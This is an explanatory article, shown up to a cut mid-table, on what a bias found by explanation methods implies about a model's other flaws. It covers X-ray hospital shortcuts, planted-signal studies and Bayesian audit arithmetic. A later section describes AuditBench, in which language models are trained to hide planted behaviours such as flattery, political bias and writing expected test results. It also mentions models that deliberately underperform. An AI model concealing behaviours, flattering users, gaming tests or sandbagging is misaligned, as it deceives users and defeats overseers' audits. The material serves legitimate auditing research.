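# What a bias found by an explanation method says about a model's other flaws

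## Bias findings and the two questions they raise

A machine-learning model can reach the right answer for a reason unrelated to its task. Auditors look for such cases with explanation methods, techniques that report which inputs, concepts, training examples or internal features a model's output depends on. A bias finding is a report from one of these methods that the model depends on something it should not use, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray or the sex of a job applicant.

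In a well-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays pooled from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new images from the same two institutions, it reached an AUC of 0.931. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.815. The pooled score also overstated how well the model detected pneumonia within each institution, where its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so the model could gain accuracy by recognizing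 the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital an image came from. Heatmaps for this network, which colour the regions that contribute most to an output, pointed to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Accounts of the study tend to confuse this network with the pneumonia detector, but the heatmaps show only that the token was available as a clue to the hospital. The evidence against the detector comes from another experiment, in which the team drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases at each. With equal shares, the detector scored 0.739 on images from those institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641 respectively.

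In a simplified case, a classifier scores well, but an explanation shows that it relies on a hospital tag. The first question is what else may be wrong with the classifier. The developer will then attempt a repair, meaning any change to data, training, weights or prompts that should remove the bias. The second question is whether a successful repair justifies trusting the model again.

### What explanation methods report

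Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a standard example. LIME cuts an image into patches, greys out random subsets of them and records the model's output *f* for each altered copy *z*. It then fits a simple linear model *g* that minimises the sum of π(*z*)·(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The result is a short list of patches, or of words in a text, each with a positive or negative weight.

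Concept tests score how strongly each concept a person would name, such as "grass" or "metal token", pushes the model towards a class. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applies this idea to a classifier that separates Alaskan Malamutes from Siberian huskies. The important concepts included grass and the tops of human heads, neither of which determines a dog's breed.

Training-example ranking orders training images by their estimated influence on a given prediction. An image's influence is how much the prediction would change if the developer had left that image out of training. If the top-ranked images for a pneumonia diagnosis came from Mount Sinai regardless of the state of the lungs, an auditor would have reason to check whether the model relies on which hospital an image came from.

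A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a finished model while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The probe predicts something other than what the model was trained to predict, such as the patient's sex, and researchers measure its accuracy.

Sparse features come from research on language models, where a single neuron rarely has a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can see which inputs activate each feature most strongly, but someone still has to decide what the feature means. Researchers have since applied the technique to images. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the training X-rays show a chest drain in every patient with a collapsed lung. An AI auditor receives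 the five images that activate a feature most strongly and scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of disease) to 10 (clearly spurious).

Any of these methods can miss a flaw or report one that does not exist. An audit's detection rate is the probability that it finds an existing flaw, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a nonexistent one.

### Encoding and reliance

The hospital tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature, such as "Mount Sinai token, therefore probably pneumonia." The rule works on the training data but fails where the correlation doesn't hold, as in Indiana. The cause there is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

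Reliance and encoding are easy to confuse. Reliance is how much the output changes when the feature alone changes. One could measure it by painting out the token and running the image again. Encoding is the presence of information about the hospital somewhere inside the model, whether or not the output uses it. Probes measure encoding, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why that is not enough to show reliance. Two tasks can draw on the same internal features but weight them differently, and a probe learns its own weights. It may therefore recover a patient's race from a disease detector whose final layer makes no use of race.

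How easily a characteristic can be recovered from a model can differ widely from how much the model relies on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both on 230,697 X-rays. Probes recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting the linear trace of sex from the models' activations lowered the AUROC for detecting diseases and other findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the detection AUROC by 0.018, the largest loss among 24 patient characteristics. The subtraction removed only linear traces, and a more flexible network could still recover sex afterwards. When the team removed five of the characteristics by a nonlinear method, however, heart failure again ranked at the top and sex and race at the bottom.

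Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head, a component that selects which parts of an image to draw on, that favoured corner text over the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Switching it off in a diagnostic classifier changed 5% of predictions, and predictions changed no more often on the affected images than on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same signal and that tests of outputs therefore miss the shortcut. They may be right, but a classifier that did not rely on the corner text at all would give the same result. They also first identified the head in a model pretrained on general images, which was not trained to diagnose and so could not have learned a shortcut to a diagnosis.

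### Why a good test score does not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so any correlation in the first also appears in the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images with the same layout but does no better than chance once the shapes move, because it learned position. Test scores on the original layout could not have shown whether it was using position or shape, because both rules give the same answers there.

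Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It minimises the average error over the training set, a procedure also called empirical risk minimisation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, divide the data into groups *g*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and contrast two quantities:

- average loss = Σ P(*g*) · (mean loss in group *g*)
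- worst-group loss = the largest mean loss in any group *g*

Suppose the tag and the diagnosis agree on 95% of the X-rays. A rule that uses only the tag then gets those 95% right and the rest wrong, including every X-ray of a pneumonia patient at the hospital where pneumonia is rare. If the tag is also easier to learn than the look of an infected lung, training will favour it.

A model can score higher than another on a test set and still do worse on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into atheist and Christian. One learned from the raw posts, in which the word "Posting", part of the message header, occurred almost only in the atheist class. The other learned from posts with many such words removed by hand. The first classifier scored higher on the ordinary test set (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of websites (57.3% to 69.0%).

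Splitting the test set by a suspect feature helps, but only if someone has already suspected and labelled that feature. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older model for collapsed lungs that scored 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on those without. For the newer MedCLIP model they found a much smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812. But some of their drain labels came from an automatic labeller, and three of five images they inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none.

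### Spurious features and protected attributes

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or policy restricts using in decisions. The correlation behind a model's reliance on a protected attribute has a different source from the one behind its reliance on a hospital tag, so a repair should have a different goal.

The tag carries information by accident, because the researchers pooled data from two institutions with very different patients. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls such correlations sampling-induced and separates them from correlations that hold in the world itself. A hiring model trained on past decisions may learn the second kind. If recruiters favoured men, sex does correlate with success in the record, and the model may go on predicting accurately at any firm with a similar history.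 The model is objectionable because it repeats the old decisions, and testing it on new data may never reveal that.

In medicine, the attribute a model relies on may be relevant to the diagnosis. Age, for example, changes the probability of many diseases, and it was among the five characteristics that the models of Kim and colleagues depended on most. Often the data are not enough to determine whether the attribute is relevant. In one of the collections that Glocker and colleagues studied, fluid around the lungs appeared on 41% of scans from White patients and 33% of scans from Black patients, but the Black patients were also several years younger on average. A model that tracks this difference could be picking up age, unequal access to care or something else. Deleting every trace of age might remove information a doctor would want, which deleting the hospital tag does not.

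For this reason, auditors often report a fairness gap, the difference in a stated error rate between two groups of people, instead of reliance or alongside it. Neither measure can replace the other. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the gap in AUROC between racial groups averaged 0.069, while subtracting the linear trace of race lowered the models' AUROC by only 0.0015.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

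Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to understand spoken questions and tap out the answers with a hoof. Careful examination showed that he was responding to slight movements in questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get good results from an unintended cue.

The standard demonstration with an explanation method is the wolf-and-snow experiment in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Because the team planted the flaw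 on purpose, the experiment tests whether people can read an explanation of it, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. *LIMEtree* (2020) also casts doubt on the explanation. LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, so a hidden patch of snow still looks like snow. The explanation changes when the patches are filled with black instead.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that such failures are symptoms of one underlying problem. Their examples include a network that misses cows standing on a beach, language models whose accuracy drops to chance once superficial cues disappear, and the pneumonia detector that does poorly at an unfamiliar hospital.

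### A bad batch, or one flaw fewer

That claim supports one of two intuitions about what a bias finding means, which is that one flaw is a reason to suspect others. A model's flaws share a training set and a training method, and the same developers missed them. Zech and colleagues found another possible shortcut of the same kind within Mount Sinai. A network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which stored their images differently, and the team noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. They did not show that the pneumonia detector used this difference, although it was available to the detector.

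The opposite view is that finding a bias is partly good news, since it shows that the audit works and tells the developer what to fix. Each bias corrected leaves one fewer in the model, and a model with no known biases may simply not have been examined closely. Ribeiro and colleagues have evidence for this view too. They asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to strike out words that looked irrelevant in the explanations of the newsgroup classifier. After three rounds and about eleven minutes of work per classifier, the retrained versions did much better on the fresh websites. The balanced cohorts of Zech and colleagues also support this view. Once both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia, the measured difference between home and Indiana almost disappeared, although few Indiana patients had pneumonia and the margin of error was wide.

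Which intuition fits a given model depends on how far its flaws share a cause and how many of them the audit would have caught, and a statistical estimate can include both. The two intuitions also disagree about repairs. Developers often work in an audit-and-patch cycle, repairing the flaw an audit finds and then having the system tested again. The proofreader would expect each round to shorten the list of flaws, while the inspector of cups would point out that the new test covers the flaw everyone already knows about. Painting out the metal token would remove one sign of the hospital, but in a sample of NIH images, Zech and colleagues found that on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

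## How reliably explanation methods find biases

Both intuitions apply only if the reported bias is real. What an auditor can infer from a finding depends on the method's detection rate, its false alarm rate, and how likely the bias was before anyone looked.

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. If *p* is the probability of the bias before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

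P(bias is real, given a report) = *p*·*d* / (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of X-ray classifiers trained on pooled hospital data rely on a hospital tag, and that a heatmap audit has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. Among 1,000 such classifiers, the audit flags 210 of the 300 that rely on the tag and 140 of the 700 that do not. A reported bias is therefore real in 210 of 350 cases, or 60%. That is double the original 30%, but an auditor who acted on every report would still be wrong 40% of the time. Of the 650 classifiers that the audit passes, 90 (about 14%) rely on the tag.

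The result is sensitive to the starting probability. If only 5% of classifiers relied on the feature in question, the same report would be right about 16% of the time. This matters for audits that check many features without a specific reason to suspect any of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.2, an auditor who checks 20 features that the model ignores should expect four false reports.

Researchers can't measure either error rate on a model whose biases are unknown, so they plant a bias and count how often a method finds it.

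### The planted tag, stripe and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether explanations would help her discover this, they trained image classifiers on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. In the bone-age task, for example, every X-ray in the pre-puberty class carried the tag "MGH".

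Training on altered images does not guarantee that the model uses the alteration, so the team measured reliance directly with what they call a spurious score:

spurious score = P(*f*(*x* + *c*) = *j*, given *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*)

Here *x* is an image without the planted signal, *c* is the signal, and *j* is the class that the signal accompanied in training. The score is the share of images that switch to class *j* when the signal is added. If pasting "MGH" onto X-rays of older teenagers' hands makes the model classify nearly all of them as pre-puberty, the score is close to 1. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The study therefore compares models that rely very strongly on a signal with models that barely rely on one, and a deployed model may well fall somewhere between.

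They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model, using three measures:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's explanation of an image that contains the signal with an ideal explanation, which gives weight to the signal alone. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the spurious and the normal model on images without the signal. This is the situation of an auditor who does not know what to look for. A high value means that the spurious model's explanations look ordinary.
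- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models on images with the signal. A high value means that the normal model's explanations also seem to show reliance.

The team scored heatmaps with a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested four heatmap methods, all based on how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. The ranges below are for the bone-age task.

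| Measure | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The spurious model's heatmaps marked the tag when it was in the picture, but they failed to reveal the blur even when it was present. False alarms were a problem for the tag too, because a normal model's heatmaps also tended to highlight it. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but was also the method most prone to false alarms.

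The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images gave no warning, yet three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on their scale. The spurious model's heatmaps therefore differed from the normal model's. But heatmaps from two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ as much, and an auditor with a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

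Concept tests produced fewer false alarms. The team used TCAV, which trains a linear classifier on a model's activations to separate images that show a concept from images that do not, then measures how much a class score changes as the activations move in that concept's direction. When someone supplied the tag, stripe and blur as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but missed the blur. It did not falsely flag the normal models. But TCAV can test only the concepts someone names. When the list contained only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the rankings for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Software that proposes concepts by segmenting images isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

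Training-example ranking had the same limitation and another. For a test image with the tag, the training images that ranked highest for a spurious model also had the tag, so an auditor who chose such an image could spot the pattern. But a common quality check for this method counts how many top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. Because the tag and the class occurred together, that count was higher for the spurious models, and an auditor who relied on it would have trusted them more.

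### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw the dog-breed classifier's predictions with heatmaps, concept scores or ranked training examples, except for a control group that saw only the predictions. All participants rated whether they would recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals.

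None of the three methods led uninformed participants to reject the spurious model. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with each method, compared with 4 in the control group, so the explanations made them only somewhat warier. Those who saw ranked training examples also gave the normal model a 3, so they were no warier of the spurious model than of the normal one.

Among participants who knew what to look for, only those with concept scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Those with heatmaps or training examples still gave it a 3. Most students in the wolf-and-snow experiment did notice the snow, but it filled the background.

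### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures of Adebayo and colleagues underrate explanations. As part of their reply, they used these measures to score two artificial heatmaps, an "ideal" one that always marked the planted signal and one made of random noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal heatmap received 1.000 and the noise 0.965. The measure barely separates the two, so it is a poor basis for judging how good real explanations are.

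Cardozo and colleagues replaced visual similarity with a test of whether a trained classifier could predict, from an explanation alone, if the model behind it relied on a spurious signal. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30 of each kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 means the explanations carried no usable information.

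Every method beat 0.5 on both simple image collections. On the collection of flat shapes, heatmaps scored from 0.717 to 0.831, depending on the signal, and rankings of training examples scored from 0.795 to 0.887. On the collection of three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored between 0.987 and 1.00. The classifier even succeeded on images that had no planted signal and came from classes the signal had never accompanied, although a person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing unusual.

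The two studies are compatible, because explanations can contain traces of a bias that people miss, and it was people who failed in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. But the classifier built by Cardozo and colleagues was trained on explanations from 140 models with known labels, half of which had the signal it was meant to detect. An auditor who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular bias has no such training set. Building one requires choosing a signal to plant, so the method works best for biases that someone has already thought of.

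### Confirming that the model relies on the feature

Once an explanation suggests that a model relies on a feature, an auditor can check by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. The spurious score does this by adding the feature. The auditor can also remove the feature, for example by painting out the metal token, or swap it by replacing the token in one hospital's image with another hospital's.

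A probe cannot replace this check, because it measures encoding and never changes the output.

In the illustrative example, a heatmap report raised the probability of reliance on the tag to 60%. Suppose the auditor then pastes the tag onto untagged images, and this test is positive for 90% of models that rely on the tag and 5% of those that do not. A positive result raises the probability to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 96%. A negative result lowers it to about 14%, the same as if the heatmap had shown nothing and the auditor had not run this test.

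The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, but they may not. A heatmap may highlight a bright patch in the corner because it is bright, and the patch may change the prediction because the training images had none there. Pasting a meaningless patch of the same size and brightness is a sensible control. *LIMEtree* showed that the result of removing a region depends on what fills the gap. If a model can recognise the hospital from dozens of other regions, removing one token will barely change its prediction. A negative result from removal is therefore weaker evidence than a positive result from adding a patch.

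Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, used both a probe and a swap on features that people wouldn't notice in a picture. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, and these traces can correlate with the subject of the picture. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a model can gain accuracy by detecting the focal length.

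To test whether models do so, the team recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 22 compression settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied how many images followed the assignment. They used the probe to predict the compression setting from the model's activations. For the swap, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images, once with the correct class sharing its compression and once with the wrong classes sharing it. The difference in accuracy between the two runs measures the model's reliance on compression, and would be zero for a model that ignored it.

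As the correlation between compression and class grew stronger, both figures rose. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, most clearly at the strongest correlations, but rose on test images compressed like the training set. A developer who had randomly split one collection into training and test sets would have seen only the improvement. Although only compression was correlated with the classes, the camera's make and the aperture also became easier to recover, so the models had become more sensitive to a whole family of traces.

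The probe and the swap gave different results in a second experiment. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which camera settings correlated strongly, moderately or weakly with the subject. Reliance, as measured by the swap, was consistently highest in models trained on the strong set and tended to be lowest in those trained on the weak one, but the probe results showed no such clear order.

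Heatmaps are badly suited to finding compression traces because compression affects the whole image, leaving no particular region to highlight. In this respect, the traces are more like the background blur than the tag. An auditor can still test for them by recompressing images and comparing the predictions, but must first suspect that compression matters.

### AuditBench

Since 2022, much of this research has moved to language models, where the flaw is often a pattern of behaviour and the auditor is often another language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 language models built with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at the AI company Anthropic.

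The team planted each behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, which means training the finished model further. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour as a known fact about the model. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour when asked. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger version also penalised examples of disclosure. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models.

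The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
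| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply. These tools need no access to the model's internals. The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the entire gain came from the helper.

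Tools that read or alter activations, the closest to the explanation methods above, gave mixed results. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment, and under the stronger concealment the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they helped considerably with a model biased against AI regulation. The agent recognised the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it had a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation.

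How a behaviour was trained into the model affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output directly to a language model and asked it whether the output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

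The agent often neglected text completion, a useful tool, and never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. Noisy evidence also misled the agent. Honesty steering adds a direction to the target's activations that should make its answers more truthful, but steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on those. The agent also sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Adebayo and colleagues had found much the same in people, who could look at an accurate heatmap and still recommend the model.

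The success rates in AuditBench are detection rates, and they are generous because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. They give almost no information about false alarms, since every model in the set has a planted behaviour. Audits that include harmless models seem harder. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks while three were harmless decoys. The team classified one of the five correctly.

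AuditBench also provides some evidence about false alarms. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for faults that nobody had planted. It found one real fault, in which models trained with the stronger concealment continued past their own reply and wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and reran the experiments. The scan also flagged other odd behaviours, but none of them appeared even 1% of the time in about 17,000 new samples from the affected models. Resampling tests a suspected fault much as pasting the tag into an image tests a suspected bias in a classifier, and here it did not confirm most kinds of fault that the scan had flagged.

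### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, there is another way to search. Kocher and colleagues run both versions on the same ordinary web text and subtract their scores for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a token *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

Δ(*v*, *x*) = score after fine-tuning − score before

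One method records the tokens whose scores increase most at each position, then counts which tokens recur. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else. The method can detect this even if the model's output doesn't change, because it also registers tokens that remain too improbable to appear. On models with many planted biases, a single pass over general text produced tokens related to about a third of the biases, without any question aimed at a particular one.

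This improves on the 2022 methods, which needed someone to name the suspect feature. But the auditor still has to interpret the list of words, and for two thirds of the biases the list contained no recognisable sign.

Other methods subtract one model's weights from the other's. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), keeps only the strongest single direction in each matrix of weight changes. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, this preserves the planted behaviour and removes the training that concealed it. On AuditBench, the technique did much better than earlier methods for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for those trained on conversations. A companion technique amplifies the difference between the two models' token scores while they generate text.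 It matched these results, and it also worked without the earlier version of the model, using a model with a safety prompt for comparison instead.

Explanation methods may not need access to a model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved method based on a language model performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more abstract terms. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with two models to compare beat agents with one when the change was subtle. However, on a model trained to have a secret behaviour, the agents with two models found many real differences from the original but missed the intended one. The post attributes this failure to the test model.

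Comparing two versions of a model also reveals only what changed between them, so it misses any bias the earlier version already had. For the pneumonia detector, the earlier version would typically be a network trained on general photographs, so the shortcut would be mixed in with nearly everything the network later learned about X-rays. The good results come from models with one narrow addition. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arose gradually throughout training.

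### What a clean report is worth

An audit that finds nothing is evidence of a sound model only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there were one. In the illustrative example, a clean heatmap report lowered the probability that the model relied on the hospital tag from 30% to 14%. That example assumed a detection rate of 0.7 and a visible feature that the auditor had in mind. For something like background blur, the detection rate may be barely higher than the false alarm rate. With a detection rate of 0.25 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, the same clean report would lower the probability only from 30% to 29%.

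The AuditBench figures allow a similar estimate for language models. It again uses a starting probability of 30%, and it generously assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, so a clean result would lower the probability to about 5%. For the hardest group, where the average success rate was 22.2%, a clean result would lower it only to 25%. An outside auditor may not know which group a given model resembles, and the model's developer may not know either if the behaviour arose by accident.

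A report that finds no bias is therefore most useful when it names the features the auditor tested and gives the method's detection rate for planted examples of each. If pasting in a tag and removing it did not change the model's output, the report can be strong evidence that the model does not rely on that tag. For features that nobody tested, the results since 2022 justify being only slightly less suspicious, and it is safest to assume that an ordinary heatmap would have missed any traces people cannot see.

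## What one found flaw says about the number not found

Once an auditor has confirmed a finding, a small statistical model can estimate how many other flaws the audit missed.

### A model with an unknown flaw rate

Suppose the number of flaws in a classifier follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with mean λ. This flaw rate varies between classifiers, and the auditor doesn't know its value. Before the audit, a Gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution with mean *a*/*b* describes her beliefs about it. The audit then finds each flaw independently with probability *p*, the detection rate.

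For any given λ, the number of flaws found is Poisson with mean *p*λ, the number missed is Poisson with mean (1 − *p*)λ, and the two are independent. Findings therefore carry information about the missed flaws only through what they reveal about λ. After *k* findings, Bayes' rule multiplies the auditor's prior by the probability of *k* findings. Leaving out constants, this gives

λ^(*a*−1) · e^(−*b*λ) × λ^*k* · e^(−*p*λ) = λ^(*a*+*k*−1) · e^(−(*b*+*p*)λ)

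This is a Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *p*) distribution, whose mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *p*). Since the audit misses a share 1 − *p* of the flaws,

expected number unfound = (1 − *p*)(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *p*)

One can read *a* and *b* as past experience, as if the auditor had already examined *b* classifiers completely and found *a* flaws in them. The new audit adds *k* flaws and a fraction *p* of a complete examination to that experience.

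With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the auditor expects two flaws. The table compares a weak audit with a strong one.

| Flaws found | Expected unfound, *p* = 0.3 | Expected unfound, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 0.56 |

The "before" row gives the number of flaws that the auditor expects to miss. After the audit, the estimate of missed flaws is always higher with one finding than with none, because each finding adds (1 − *p*)/(*b* + *p*) to it. But the estimate rises above its level before the audit only if the audit found more flaws than expected (*k* > *pa*/*b*). The weak audit should find 0.6 flaws on average, so a single finding raises the estimate from 1.40 to 1.62. The strong audit should find 1.6, so a single finding lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.33.

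The chance that an audit missed at least one flaw can be substantial even when the expected number of missed flaws is below one. In this model, the probability that the audit missed nothing is ((*b* + *p*)/(*b* + 1))^(*a*+*k*). After one finding, the chance that it missed at least one flaw is 73% for the weak audit and 27% for the strong one.

### When a finding says nothing, or something good

The bad-batch intuition holds in this example because the auditor is unsure of the flaw rate. If she knew that λ was exactly 2, the weak audit would leave an expected 1.40 flaws unfound, however many it found. The intuition that a found bias is one less to worry about would hold if she knew instead that every classifier had exactly two flaws. A clean audit would then leave both unfound, and each finding would reduce that number by one.

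Insurers face the same problem when they estimate how many accidents have happened but not yet led to a claim. The actuary Hugh White asked what an insurer should do if reported losses were 8% above expectation. It could lower its reserve for unreported losses because claims seemed to be arriving early, leave the reserve alone because the excess was probably chance, or raise it because the original expectation was probably too low. White thought all three answers reasonable, and *Loss Development Using Credibility* (Brosius, 1993) showed that each is right under different assumptions. Its examples include a fixed total, a Poisson total with a known mean, and a total with a negative binomial distribution, which a Poisson count has when its rate follows a Gamma distribution.

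Brosius also gave a general test, based on the best straight-line estimate. The reserve should rise with the number of reports if the covariance of the reported and total numbers exceeds the variance of the reported number. When every flaw has the same chance of detection, each flaw found raises the expected number not found if the variance of the number of flaws across classifiers exceeds its mean, which is more variation than a Poisson distribution allows. In the example above, the variance is 4 and the mean is 2. Brosius also worked through a case with less variation, in which a year was equally likely to bring two, three, four, five or six claims and half of them arrived by year end. The expected number outstanding fell from 2.68 after no reports to 0.75 after five.

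How strongly an auditor should react to finding a flaw therefore depends on how much she thinks classifiers differ in their number of flaws. In the next table, the expected number of flaws stays at two and the detection rate at 0.3, so all three auditors start out expecting to miss 1.40 flaws.

| Belief about classifiers | None found | One found | Three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much alike (*a* = 20, *b* = 10) | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
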